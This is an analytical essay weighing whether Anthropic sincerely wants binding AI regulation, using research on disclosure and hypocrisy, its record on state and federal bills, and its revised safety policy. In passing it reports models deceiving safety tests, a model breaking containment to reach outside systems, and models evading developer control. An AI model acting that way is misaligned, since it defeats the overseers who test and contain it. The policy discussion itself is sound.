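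Hot Air also complains that the law would bind only American developers, although Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, can cost up to 30 times less. By itself, that would make the law worse for Anthropic, so the self-interest argument must also assume that Washington would shut Chinese models out. Amodei does want to keep export controls, which limit the sale of advanced chips to China and hurt Chinese rivals. Of all his proposals, these burden Anthropic least relative to those rivals.

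The self-interest reading also partly conflicts with the legitimization worry. If Anthropic wants binding rules because they would weaken its competitors, it still wants them, and its statement that voluntary commitments are not enough is a sincere request. Critics could still argue that the law would be bad. But an official who believes the self-interest reading may dismiss even a sincere warning as lobbying and remain comfortable with self-regulation.

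### Which proposals would cost Anthropic more

Amodei answers that the regulation Anthropic supports "applies entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies", so it would not hamper small ones. This matches the framework the company published in June, which places duties on developers of the most capable models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei also wrote that month that even more aggressive regulation might become necessary. A company that only wanted a barrier against start-ups would have little reason to invite rules it can't predict.

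The reply depends on which models the law would cover. A Hot Air article includes the claim that sample legislation Anthropic circulated in Congress would cover any model trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOPs (floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps). California and New York set their thresholds at 10²⁶, and the article puts today's frontier models at about 10²⁷. If that is right, the sample bill would cover models trained with a hundredth of the computing power used at the frontier. Suppose a frontier model costs $1 billion to train and compliance costs $20 million, or 2 percent of the training cost. A model trained with a hundredth of the computing power might cost $10 million, so the same compliance would cost twice as much as the training.

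The article doesn't include the bill's text, which might exempt companies with low revenue, for instance. But anyone with a copy could check the claim, and a threshold of 10²⁵ with no such exemption would be strong evidence against Amodei's reply.

Even with a high threshold, his answer addresses only small companies. Whether he is speaking against Anthropic's interest depends on how the law would affect its large rivals, and that varies by proposal.

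| Proposal | Likely cost to Anthropic compared with other leading US developers |
|---|---|
| Risk assessments before training or internal use | Lower, because it has already begun doing them |
| Government power to block a model | Higher if Anthropic has the most capable model, lower if a rival does |
| Embedded evaluators | Lower, because it already works with some |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps with research | Lower than for a rival that doesn't wait at all, but higher if Anthropic's models are ahead |
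| Capability thresholds with required safeguards | Higher for whichever company reaches them first |
| Export controls on chips | About the same, while Chinese rivals lose more |

Anthropic's own conduct complicates the comparison, as the waiting period shows. If Anthropic already waits 14 days and a rival doesn't wait, a law requiring a 60-day wait would add 46 days for Anthropic and 60 for the rival. A 90-day requirement would add 76 and 90. Either law would add 14 more days for the rival than for Anthropic, and so would remove a competitive disadvantage that Anthropic had imposed on itself.

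The same is true of any good practice that a company adopts early. The more Anthropic does voluntarily, the less a law would cost it compared with its rivals, and the less its support for the law looks like a sacrifice. Its voluntary conduct can therefore make its disclaimer less believable. The exception is Amodei's proposal to let the government block models, because no amount of voluntary preparation can guarantee a regulator's approval. Of all his proposals, this is the best evidence that he is willing to accept a law that could seriously hurt Anthropic.

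Some of the argument for a law doesn't depend on Anthropic's motives. Whether one careless developer could endanger everybody is a question about AI, and an official can ask researchers who have no stake in the company.

### Disclosing a conflict of interest

Amodei admitted in September that Anthropic chooses what to include in its reports on its own models. This is close to disclosing a conflict of interest, and such disclosures have a mixed record. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found that disclosure can make biased advice worse without making the audience cautious enough.

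In the experiment, 147 undergraduates played either advisers or estimators. An adviser examined a jar of coins closely and suggested its value to an estimator, who saw the jar for only about ten seconds from about three feet away. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, while others earned more when the estimator guessed high. In half of the cases where the adviser was paid for high guesses, a notice in large bold type under the suggestion told the estimator how the adviser was paid.

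The six jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested $16.48, advisers with a hidden conflict suggested $20.16, and advisers with a disclosed conflict suggested $24.16. Because honest people also misjudge coins, the researchers asked the advisers for their private estimates too. Advisers with a hidden conflict suggested $3.32 more than they privately estimated, and those with a disclosed conflict suggested over $7 more. An estimator who read the disclosure therefore had to discount the suggestion by $4 more than an unwarned estimator to reach the same figure.

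The researchers give two explanations. Advisers who expect the audience to discount what they say may exaggerate to compensate. Advisers may also feel that misleading an audience is fair once it has been warned, which the researchers call moral licensing. If the first explanation applies to Anthropic, the company will make increasingly strong claims as listeners become suspicious. If moral licensing applies, it will feel freer to relax its safeguards once it has told everyone not to rely on them.

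The comparison has limits. The experimenters wrote the notice, whereas Amodei volunteered his admission. The advisers also had little reputation to protect, because the students were anonymous and the experimenter shuffled the advisers' reports in every round. Anthropic will need the same legislators' trust next year. Evidence from medicine, where reputations are at stake, is less discouraging. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* reports that a Massachusetts disclosure law reduced prescriptions of several kinds of drug, although a federal law had little effect on average payments from drug companies to doctors. But those laws required disclosure, while Anthropic decides what to admit.

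A related experiment suggests how a voluntary policy could influence officials who have heard the warning. Cain and Moore asked 112 students to estimate quantities such as the population of the United States, first showing them a suggested figure that was 50 percent too high or too low. Some students read that the figure came from a person trying to make them answer too high or too low, and others read that it was random. The suggested figures strongly affected their answers, and none of the warnings made a significant difference.

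This pull towards a number people have just seen is called anchoring, and expertise doesn't remove it. In another study Cain cites, changing a property's listing price changed how much professional estate agents thought it was worth. An official could therefore accept that a 14-day wait is too short and still settle on one close to 14 days.

### Admitting that one falls short

An official might call Anthropic a hypocrite for criticizing self-regulation while practising it. *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (Jordan, Sommers, Bloom and colleagues, 2017) suggests that admitting the inconsistency protects the company. It argues that people dislike hypocrites because their condemnation of bad behaviour falsely implies that they don't do it themselves. Participants did not harshly judge people who condemned something but admitted doing it. Admitting an unrelated fault did not help.

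Anthropic's admissions should be specific. Amodei's statement that the company has "made many mistakes" is too general to excuse any particular gap between its words and its conduct. Admitting that Anthropic's own wait is 14 days while saying the law should require 60 identifies such a gap and should make officials more forgiving.

That helps Anthropic's reputation but may make a law less likely. The same researchers found that condemning a wrong made people seem more moral than saying they didn't commit it. If this carries over to companies, Amodei may make Anthropic look more careful by telling people not to trust large technology companies than by saying that Anthropic is careful. The effect may be smaller for legislators judging a company with lobbyists than for survey respondents judging individuals. Still, a company that warns against trusting self-regulation is likely to seem like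 one that could be trusted with it.

### When a warning increases trust in the company

Candour can make officials more likely to believe what Anthropic says and more confident in how it will behave. Research that Cain cites offers some evidence for the first effect in finance, where managers who disclosed bad news about future earnings seemed more credible, at least for a while. Confidence in the company's behaviour is the problem, because it is one reason officials postpone a law.

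The earlier formula shows how the two effects could offset each other. In the invented example, an ordinary disclaimer reduced a loss of 10 points to 8. A more candid one might reach the same half of officials and persuade 0.7 of them instead of 0.5, but also make the believers trust Anthropic so much that it restores only 0.5 of their lost support instead of 0.8. The remaining loss is

10 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.5) = 8.25 points.

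More officials believe the candid version, but it helps the law slightly less. These numbers are also invented, and no experiment has measured whether candour about AI has this effect. Researchers could test it with the group in the proposed experiment that reads the strong warning, if they also asked how much people trusted the company to behave safely.

A warning about a careless competitor should be less likely to backfire in this way, because it gives even officials who fully trust Anthropic a reason to want a law.

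Candour can also give opponents an argument. Amodei had written in September that more intelligent models are better at deceiving tests, and that developers still understand only a tiny fraction of what happens inside their models. The Patriot Post quoted both admissions against his proposal, and argued that a government almost certainly understands the models no better than the companies do, so it isn't qualified to decide when one is safe. Its readers could fully believe Amodei's warning and oppose the law because of it. To answer them, he would have to explain why such a regulator should still have the power to stop developers, for example because it doesn't lose money when a release is late.

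## Comparing the statements with Anthropic's positions on legislation

Anthropic's positions on particular bills are better evidence of what it wants than its essays are, because each bill had an outcome that the company could try to change. But supporting a law does not always show that a company sincerely wants regulation. A company that wanted light rules would also back a weak bill, especially if it expected a stronger one otherwise. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on what each bill would have required Anthropic to do and what would probably have happened without the company's support.

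Anthropic's record on legislation is fairly consistent. It has backed laws that require companies to disclose their safety practices, and has fought an attempt to stop states from passing them. It has been much warier of letting officials stop a company before any harm occurs, although Amodei's 2026 essays call for that power.

### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. The early version would also have created a state office to oversee these developers and let the attorney general seek penalties before any harm had occurred.

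In July 2024 Anthropic told the legislature that it would support the bill only with amendments. It wanted to drop the new office and most enforcement that could happen before any harm occurred. It proposed instead that a company be liable if a catastrophe happened and its safety plan had been inadequate. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions would work, so the state shouldn't prescribe them. In August Wiener removed the office and limited financial penalties to cases where harm had occurred or was imminent.

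On 21 August Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. He pointed out that some companies still had no safety policy, that others were vague about theirs, and that nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about its tests. This warning was well placed because it went to the person deciding on the bill, a few weeks before a trade coalition cited voluntary commitments to him as a reason for a veto. Newsom vetoed the bill, which would have created the first safety measures of their kind in the United States (Fortune, 2025).

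Sending the letter had some downside for Anthropic, which could have stayed silent while OpenAI opposed the bill. But because Anthropic qualified its support with "probably", Newsom could still say that even the most safety-minded developer had doubts. The amendments had also removed much of what would have constrained Anthropic, so the letter is only modest evidence that the company wanted a strict law.

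### The proposed ban on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from making or enforcing their own AI rules for ten years, which is known as federal preemption. The bill included no federal safety rules to replace the state ones. Fortune reported that it covered AI models, AI systems and automated decision systems, so it could have blocked state rules on anything from chatbots to hiring software.

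*Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Anthropic lobbied members of Congress to vote against the proposed ban on state AI regulation. Its unnamed sources said that this angered White House staff working on AI, who had come to see the company as an obstacle. Most other technology chief executives were trying to win the administration's favour at the time. Amodei then criticized the ban publicly. Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push* quotes him as saying that without a federal plan, the ban would produce "the worst of both worlds", because states could not act and there would be no national policy to fall back on.

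The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. According to Commonplace's *The Patchwork Myth*, supporters tried again through the annual defence bill but withdrew the proposal after public opposition, and President Trump then issued an executive order on the subject.

Anthropic's opposition to the ten-year ban on state AI laws is the clearest evidence in its record before 2026 that it would sacrifice something for regulation. It gave up goodwill in Washington to prevent a decade with no state laws and no federal one, which a company that wanted light rules would have welcomed. The lopsided vote shows that its lobbying wasn't decisive, and *Fifty Legislatures, One Machine*, by lockestep1776, recounts that several Republican governors had also asked Congress to drop the ban. But Anthropic began lobbying before anyone knew the result, and what it expected then matters more than the final count.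 Its opposition shows that it preferred some regulation to none, but not how strict it wanted the rules to be.

### SB 53, the RAISE Act and other state laws

Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 on 8 September 2025, days before the legislature's final vote. The bill, which Wiener also wrote, required developers to publish safety frameworks, disclose risks and protect whistleblowers (Ticong, 2025, *Anthropic Backs SB 53*). Anthropic suggested three improvements. It warned that a threshold based on computing power might miss some dangerous models, wanted developers to disclose more detail about their tests, and thought regulators should be able to update the rules. The first two would have made the law stricter, and the third could have. Newsom signed the bill later that month.

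Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 probably helped, but the bill would have required few changes from the company, which said that it already followed most of the practices in it. A company might have endorsed SB 53 in the hope of avoiding anything like SB 1047.

Anthropic was less supportive of New York's RAISE Act, another disclosure law for frontier developers. When the legislature passed it in June 2025, co-founder Jack Clark said that the company had no official position, but he worried that the bill was too broad and that its fines could hurt smaller companies. One of the bill's sponsors replied that he had designed it not to apply to smaller companies. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. Anthropic then welcomed it and urged Congress to build on both laws. By then its support could no longer affect whether New York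 had a law, so that support is weak evidence of what Anthropic was willing to risk.

On the page that accompanied Amodei's June 2026 essay, Anthropic said it had supported several recent state laws requiring companies to describe their safety practices. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists bills in Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts that take this approach. Anthropic didn't specify there which bills it backed before they passed or what changes it sought, so this general statement carries less weight than its endorsement of SB 53.

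### Lobbying and election money

Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). That total doesn't show whether the company lobbied for stricter rules or weaker ones. Some of its lobbying has nothing to do with safety, including at least $90,000 in California over the past year on policies that favour building data centres.

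Anthropic's election spending is more informative. In February 2026 it announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a political group that backs candidates who want AI safeguards. The group opposes preempting state laws unless Congress enacts stronger protections. Anthropic can't control how these candidates vote, and some may support rules it dislikes, so a company that only wanted credit for asking to be regulated would find a safer use for the money.

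Anthropic's $20 million gift is small for a company of its size, but not compared with its opponents' spending. thezvi quotes a report that Meta put $65 million into its own AI campaign for the midterm elections and later withdrew $25 million. The remaining $40 million is twice what Anthropic gave.

### The Advanced AI Framework

In June 2026 Anthropic followed its call for binding rules with a detailed proposal, the *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026). The framework recommends that large developers test their models for the four dangers Amodei listed in his June essay, publish a risk report at least every six months, and tell the government about critical safety incidents within 15 days.

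The framework also removes most of the grounds for suspecting that Anthropic wanted to burden start-ups. Hot Air complained about a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs. Under the framework, a developer would have to exceed that threshold and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A start-up that spends $10 million to train a model would be exempt. The complaint would still be fair against a bill without the financial test, but such a bill would depart from what Anthropic published.

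Each developer would have to engage an independent evaluator, who would see the unredacted risk reports and could publish disagreements with them. Anthropic suggested paying evaluators with government money or from a common industry fund, which partly answers Karpf's worry that they would depend on the companies they inspect. It also suggested that an agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, so that companies couldn't choose a lenient one.

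Anthropic listed options for how an agency could block models but didn't choose among them. An agency might act when a developer failed to publish its reports, when an evaluator was unqualified or had too little access, or when an evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. It might impose fines, forbid further releases until the developer fixed the problem, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. To guard against abuse, lawmakers could require the agency to go to court first, perhaps giving it temporary powers for emergencies.

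Anthropic said Congress should preempt state law only if the federal regime "meets or exceeds the strongest measures proposed in this framework". Even then, Anthropic said, Congress should override only state rules on the specific functions the federal law covers, and companies that complied should remain liable for harm.

Axios wrote at the time that Anthropic's ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. This was true of the power to block models, which a House discussion draft from the same month did not give to any federal agency, as IAPP's *A view from DC* points out. The draft would, however, have required licensed auditors to check the largest developers every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*.

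### Congress catches up

On 23 July Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the draft's core provisions as the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace* calculates that this took seven weeks, which is very fast for Congress. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*, the bill, unlike the earlier draft, let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. Amodei had requested this power.

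Anthropic was meanwhile arguing with senators about the same power. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to proposing a bill* relays a report by Punchbowl, a Washington news outlet, that disagreements with the company had put a bipartisan Senate bill on hold. Anthropic reportedly wanted to make the bill stricter by requiring public disclosure of risks, but objected to giving the Commerce Department an "ongoing injunction power", a continuing ability to have models stopped.

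The report rests on unnamed sources, and the word "ongoing" may mean that Anthropic objected only to a permanent blocking power, not to blocking itself. If the report is accurate, though, it's the most awkward episode in Anthropic's record. Anthropic had told officials that voluntary safety was no longer enough, and they would then have seen the company hold up a bill over how the government could enforce it.

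### The October 2026 draft bill

On 16 October Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers its own bill, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that the company confirmed this the same day.

According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend a model and could not stop one by itself. It would have to show a foreseeable and imminent danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. No other federal agency or officer could independently halt a model's development, deployment or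 internal use.

Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess companies and their models. Companies could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Evaluators who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to report it. Developers would also have to publish safety frameworks and reports on new models, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents. The law would override state and local rules on public risk disclosure, third-party audits and incident reporting.

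Mother Jones concluded that the government could not regulate a model that endangered fewer than 50 people. That goes too far, because the developer would still have to test the model and publish its findings. But the government could not use this power to stop the model.

The word "imminent" may matter more than the number of deaths. Suppose one model has a 90 percent chance of killing 60 people next week, and another has a 1 percent chance of killing a million people over the next two years. The second model's expected death toll is much higher, at 10,000 compared with 54, but the first model fits the test much better. Amodei's essays are mostly about dangers like the second model's.

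Anthropic had its own reasons for wanting a judge involved. In June the Commerce Department had imposed export controls that forced the company to withdraw two models from 12 June until 1 July. The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called this a de facto licensing regime that the White House had introduced abruptly. The administration had also banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February. A company with that history could sincerely want regulation and still fear giving this government an easy way to shut it down.

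### Mowshowitz's objection and Cimino's reply

Zvi Mowshowitz attacked the bill the same weekend on his blog, thezvi, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. He thought it had better transparency rules than the FRONTIER Act but weaker enforcement and stronger preemption. FRONTIER was already a compromise from the summer, before the public knew the full story of the Hugging Face attack. He saw no reason for a safety-minded company to ask for less in October. He suspected that Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than it feared a government unable to enforce rules against everyone.

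The post also includes a reaction from Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called the bill "pretty reasonable" and gave Anthropic credit for proposing one at all. He thought a weaker emergency power made some sense for anyone who didn't trust the executive branch. But he found almost no provision for agencies to write new rules, which is odd because Anthropic had asked for regulators to be able to do that when it endorsed SB 53. He also criticized the bill for not having the government license auditors, who would compete to offer companies the cheapest and least bothersome audit.

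Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, argued that the bill would leave the public less protected than existing law. He read the bill as stopping state courts from suspending a dangerous model and requiring federal courts to weigh the harm to the developer before suspending one. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, said that the bill was weaker than Anthropic's June framework and so, by the framework's own condition, shouldn't override state law at all.

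Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered in a post that thezvi reproduces with comments. He said the draft put the June framework into legislative language for a few congressional offices and did not include everything Anthropic wanted. He said the company would revise the preemption section to make clearer that states kept an important role, such as setting standards for evaluators. He also said the bar for blocking a model couldn't be so high that the government never used the power.

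Cimino explained that the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion came directly from California law. This is accurate but only partly answers the criticism, because a threshold that is reasonable for requiring a report can be much too high for preventing a disaster. SB 53 uses the figures to help define the catastrophic risks that companies must plan for and disclose. The draft also uses them to determine when a court may stop a model, and requires the danger to be imminent.

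Mowshowitz overstated one part of his case. He complained that the Hugging Face attack would not have triggered even a report under these thresholds. Cimino said the draft required companies to report when a model broke containment and gained access to outside systems, which seems to cover that attack. The attack would still have been too small to justify blocking a model.

Mowshowitz's main answer was that, in bargaining, lawmakers treat a circulated bill as what the sponsor is asking for, so calling it a discussion text doesn't stop it from setting expectations. This is a fair point, and Anthropic's 14-day wait has a similar problem, since later proposals tend to resemble the first concrete one.

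His argument about timing depends on how likely a better law was. Suppose the state laws give 20 units of protection, the draft would give 30, and a stronger federal law next year would give 80. Waiting is better if

80*p* + 20(1 − *p*) > 30,

where *p* is the chance that the stronger law passes. This is true whenever *p* is above one sixth. If Calvin is right that the draft is worse than existing law, even a tiny chance is enough. The comparison leaves out any catastrophe that happens during the delay, and Trump could veto a stronger bill. Cimino's defence was that some members of Congress would be reluctant to pass any bill that didn't limit regulation at either the state or the federal level.

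### Whether federal law should be a floor or a ceiling

In an essay on 30 November, about six weeks after the leak, Amodei wrote that a federal bill should be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. InfoCom reports that he also wanted companies to remain liable for harm even when they complied with the new rules. The table compares the essay with the two earlier proposals.

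| | June framework | October draft | November essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| When government may block a model | Several options, including a significant risk of catastrophe | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | Unacceptable risk to the public, or a capability threshold crossed without the required safeguards |
| Automated AI research | One of four risks to test for | Not a ground for blocking a model | A waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days |
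| Evaluators | Independent, with licensing as an option | Registered with Commerce | Embedded in companies, with roughly an employee's access |
| State law | Override it only for a rigorous federal law, and narrowly | Override rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports | States free to go further in most areas |

The November essay is stronger than the October draft in every row, but it doesn't say whether states could go further on disclosure, audits and incident reports, where the draft would have overridden their rules. As lockestep1776 explains, New York's law gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident and California's gives them 15 days, so a company subject to both has to meet New York's deadline. A federal law with the framework's 15-day limit and full preemption would give that company five times as long.

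There is a reasonable case for some preemption. lockestep1776 argues that fifty state legislatures are badly placed to regulate a model's development, because a developer trains it once and offers it everywhere. Some opponents of broad preemption accept part of this. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, would leave catastrophic risks to the federal government and consumer issues such as deepfakes to the states. But he objected to the FRONTIER Act's three-year ban on state rules, calling three years "a lifetime in AI". Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, suggested that Congress match the strongest state protections and override state rules only where they directly conflict with federal law. Anthropic's June condition comes close to Butler's position,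 but the October draft does not.

The timing of the November essay supports two explanations. Cimino had promised in October to revise the preemption section, so Amodei may have been keeping that promise. But the Democrats had also won both houses of Congress in the meantime, as Stanton notes, and many of them opposed overriding state laws. A company that wanted influence in the new Congress had reason to move toward that position.

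### What a defender and a stricter critic would count

A defender compares Anthropic with other developers. Anthropic lobbied against the ban on state laws when opposing it was unpopular in the White House, endorsed SB 53 before the final vote, and gave $20 million to help elect people who want AI rules. Its October bill, despite its faults, would have let a court suspend Anthropic's own models. Even Bullock, a critic, said this was more than other leading companies had done.

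A stricter critic would judge Anthropic against its own account of the danger, and object that it asked for weaker enforcement in SB 1047, criticized the RAISE Act while the governor could still veto it, reportedly held up a Senate bill over an injunction power, and circulated a draft that fell short of its own framework. Some would discount even the November proposals. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar responded to them by promoting a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, while Amodei considers even a pause infeasible and undesirable.

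The two sides' most useful disagreement is about why Anthropic resists giving officials power to act before harm occurs. The Trump administration's treatment of Anthropic explains some of the October draft, but it can't explain the company's 2024 letter on SB 1047, when the power would have gone to a state government that had never threatened it. Anthropic argued then that nobody knew enough to prescribe precautions. Amodei largely gave up that argument in June 2026, when he wrote that the risks had clearly arrived and that it was time for binding rules.

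The fight over the 2025 ban and the election donation are therefore good evidence that Anthropic believes voluntary commitments are not enough, but much weaker evidence that it wants a regulator able to stop its work on the terms Amodei describes. Anthropic could provide better evidence by circulating a revised bill without the imminence test, or by supporting a bill in the new Congress that lets an agency act first and defend its decision in court afterwards.

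## What the weakening of voluntary commitments does to the disclaimer

To warn that voluntary commitments are not enough is partly to predict that companies will keep their promises while that is easy and loosen them when it becomes hard. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its RSP with version 3.0 and dropped its most famous promise. Officials can therefore check the prediction against the conduct of Anthropic, which continues to make it.

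### What version 3.0 changed

Earlier versions of Anthropic's RSP called it a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. As Williams and Freund point out, this implied that Anthropic would pause if the safeguards weren't ready, and version 3.0 removed the language. The company kept all its existing safeguards but loosened its promises about more capable models, where safeguards would cost much more.

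Anthropic's security commitments show the difference. RAND, an American research institute, grades how well developers protect their model weights, and its Security Level 4 would stop state-backed thieves. The old RSP reserved that level for Anthropic's own more dangerous future models, while version 3.0 only recommends it for the whole industry. If a model could help a moderately funded team of experts make a biological weapon far more damaging than COVID-19, Anthropic recommends that its developer have security roughly at Level 4, but promises for itself only protections at least as strong as ASL-3. The policy's main table lists what the company thinks would be safe next to what it will promise alone.

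The threshold for automated research also changed. The old policy required Anthropic to write an affirmative case for any model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, explaining how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but admitted that this was getting harder to rule out with confidence. Version 3.0, published two weeks later, replaced the threshold with a higher one, a model that could fit two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. A rewrite of this size must have begun well before February, so the timing doesn't prove that the close call caused the change, and Anthropic published a report on Opus 4.6's potential for sabotage anyway. Still, outsiders saw the company remove a threshold just as a model was approaching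 it.

In exchange, Anthropic promised more information. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which covers some models that it uses only internally and explains why the company decided to proceed. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals, such as keeping central records of all critical development work and using AI to search them for security threats. The goals are not binding, and Anthropic grades its own progress. A later revision tightened the policy, and since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and it approves Anthropic's choice of reviewers.

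Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". TIME also wrote that Anthropic's leaders had for years cited the promise as evidence that they would withstand market pressure. The board was the company's main internal check on the policy, but Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, summarizing the same TIME article, says that Amodei and the board approved the change unanimously.

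### The escape clause

The promise to pause always had an exception. Under the 2023 version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic made this exception much broader in the second version, from October 2024. If another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because its models would then add little to the total risk.

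The broader clause would also require Anthropic to acknowledge the overall level of risk, including the risk from its own models, and to "invest significantly in making a case to the U.S. government" for regulation. This was sensible, because if Anthropic lowered its safeguards, it would have to campaign for the law that would let it raise them again.

But the clause was in a footnote, and few people seem to have taken it in. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic gave the impression that its promise to pause was binding, and failed to correct people who believed it. That is a serious gap in the company's disclaimers, because in those years Anthropic was telling governments that voluntary commitments in general could not replace law while leaving many readers with a false belief about the central commitment in its own policy. An official who had heard every general warning could still have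 thought in 2025 that Anthropic, at least, would pause.

Anthropic rewrote the policy instead of invoking the clause, so the duty to acknowledge the risk and press for regulation never took effect. Version 3.0 has milder provisions. Anthropic says it will "strive to advance" its recommendations for the industry, partly through policy advocacy, and one of the first Roadmap goals was to publish proposals for a "regulatory ladder" of rules that become stricter as the risk grows.

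Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strict safeguards and needed a reason to lower them. Under the new one, it begins with weaker safeguards and will raise them if other companies raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. So if nobody can tell how careful its rivals are, Anthropic now keeps the weaker safeguards instead of the strict ones it would have kept before.

### Anthropic's review of its own strategy

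In its February announcement, Anthropic reviewed how the RSP was supposed to improve safety beyond the company. It had hoped that other developers would copy the policy and that governments would draw on it. When a model crossed a capability threshold, Anthropic planned to put safeguards in place and use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. It expected that by the time models needed safeguards no company could provide alone, the world would see the danger clearly enough to help.

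Anthropic thinks it succeeded in getting others to copy its approach. Other developers soon adopted similar policies, and the company credits the principles behind them with informing laws in California and New York and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. The alarms mostly failed because the tests were inconclusive, and Anthropic writes that "our internal uncertainty translates into a weak external case" for action by others. Federal action has also been slow, which the company blames on a political shift towards competitiveness and economic growth. A single company may also be unable to implement the highest safeguards alone. RAND describes its Security Level 5, which would stop the most capable attackers, as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

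This candid review concludes that the RSP did less to persuade governments to act than Anthropic had hoped. Oddly, it does not consider whether the RSP gave them a reason to wait, as critics had warned since 2023. The slow federal response is consistent with that worry, but it is equally consistent with Anthropic's own explanation, since an administration that wanted faster AI development would have responded slowly whatever the company had published.

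The review also supports the case for law less strongly than it might appear to. If Anthropic had dropped the promise only because rivals would not match it, a law binding all of them would solve the problem. But a regulator would face the same inconclusive tests, and a law would not make the evidence clearer. It could still specify who has to act when the evidence is unclear, and it could require the developer to prove that a model is safe.

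Anthropic also weakened its own promises two months before the end of the eighteen months it had given governments to act.

Anthropic could have kept the old structure and defined the higher safety levels, which it had left mostly blank, so that they were easy to meet. Few outsiders would have been able to tell. Anthropic rejected this easier option, saying it would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

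### One argument, two conclusions

Anthropic justifies version 3.0 as a response to a collective-action problem. It argues that the total risk from AI depends on what every frontier developer does. If one of them pauses while the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developer loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concludes that it can't promise to follow its recommendations for the industry on its own, and that the best way to carry them out is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers.

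A small game with invented payoffs shows how the same premise leads to both conclusions. The table gives each outcome's value to Anthropic, including whatever value it places on safety. The rival's payoffs mirror Anthropic's.

| | Rival keeps strict safeguards | Rival drops them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic keeps strict safeguards | 3 | 0 |
| Anthropic drops them | 4 | 1 |

Anthropic does better by dropping its safeguards whether the rival keeps its own (4 rather than 3) or drops them (1 rather than 0). The same is true for the rival, so both drop their safeguards and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both kept them. Suppose a law fines any company 2 for dropping its safeguards. A company that drops them then gets 2 rather than 3 if its rival keeps its own, and −1 rather than 0 if the rival drops them too, so both companies keep their safeguards and get 3 each.

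A company that wants safety and one that merely wants fewer constraints can both use the first half of this reasoning as an excuse, but only the company that wants safety has a strong reason to act on the second half. In the example, the law is worth 2 to Anthropic, twice what it gets when every company drops its safeguards. A campaign that raised the law's chances by ten percentage points would be worth 0.2, a fifth of what Anthropic gets without the law.

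Williams and Freund make the same point without the numbers. They accept that the collective-action problem is real, and argue that Anthropic should therefore have pushed harder for strong regulation than it did in early 2026. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, had written that "sufficient regulation isn't looking likely". That might be a good forecast, but Anthropic is one of the few companies whose lobbying could change the outcome. The June 2026 framework was much closer to what the argument requires, but the October draft bill moved away from it again.

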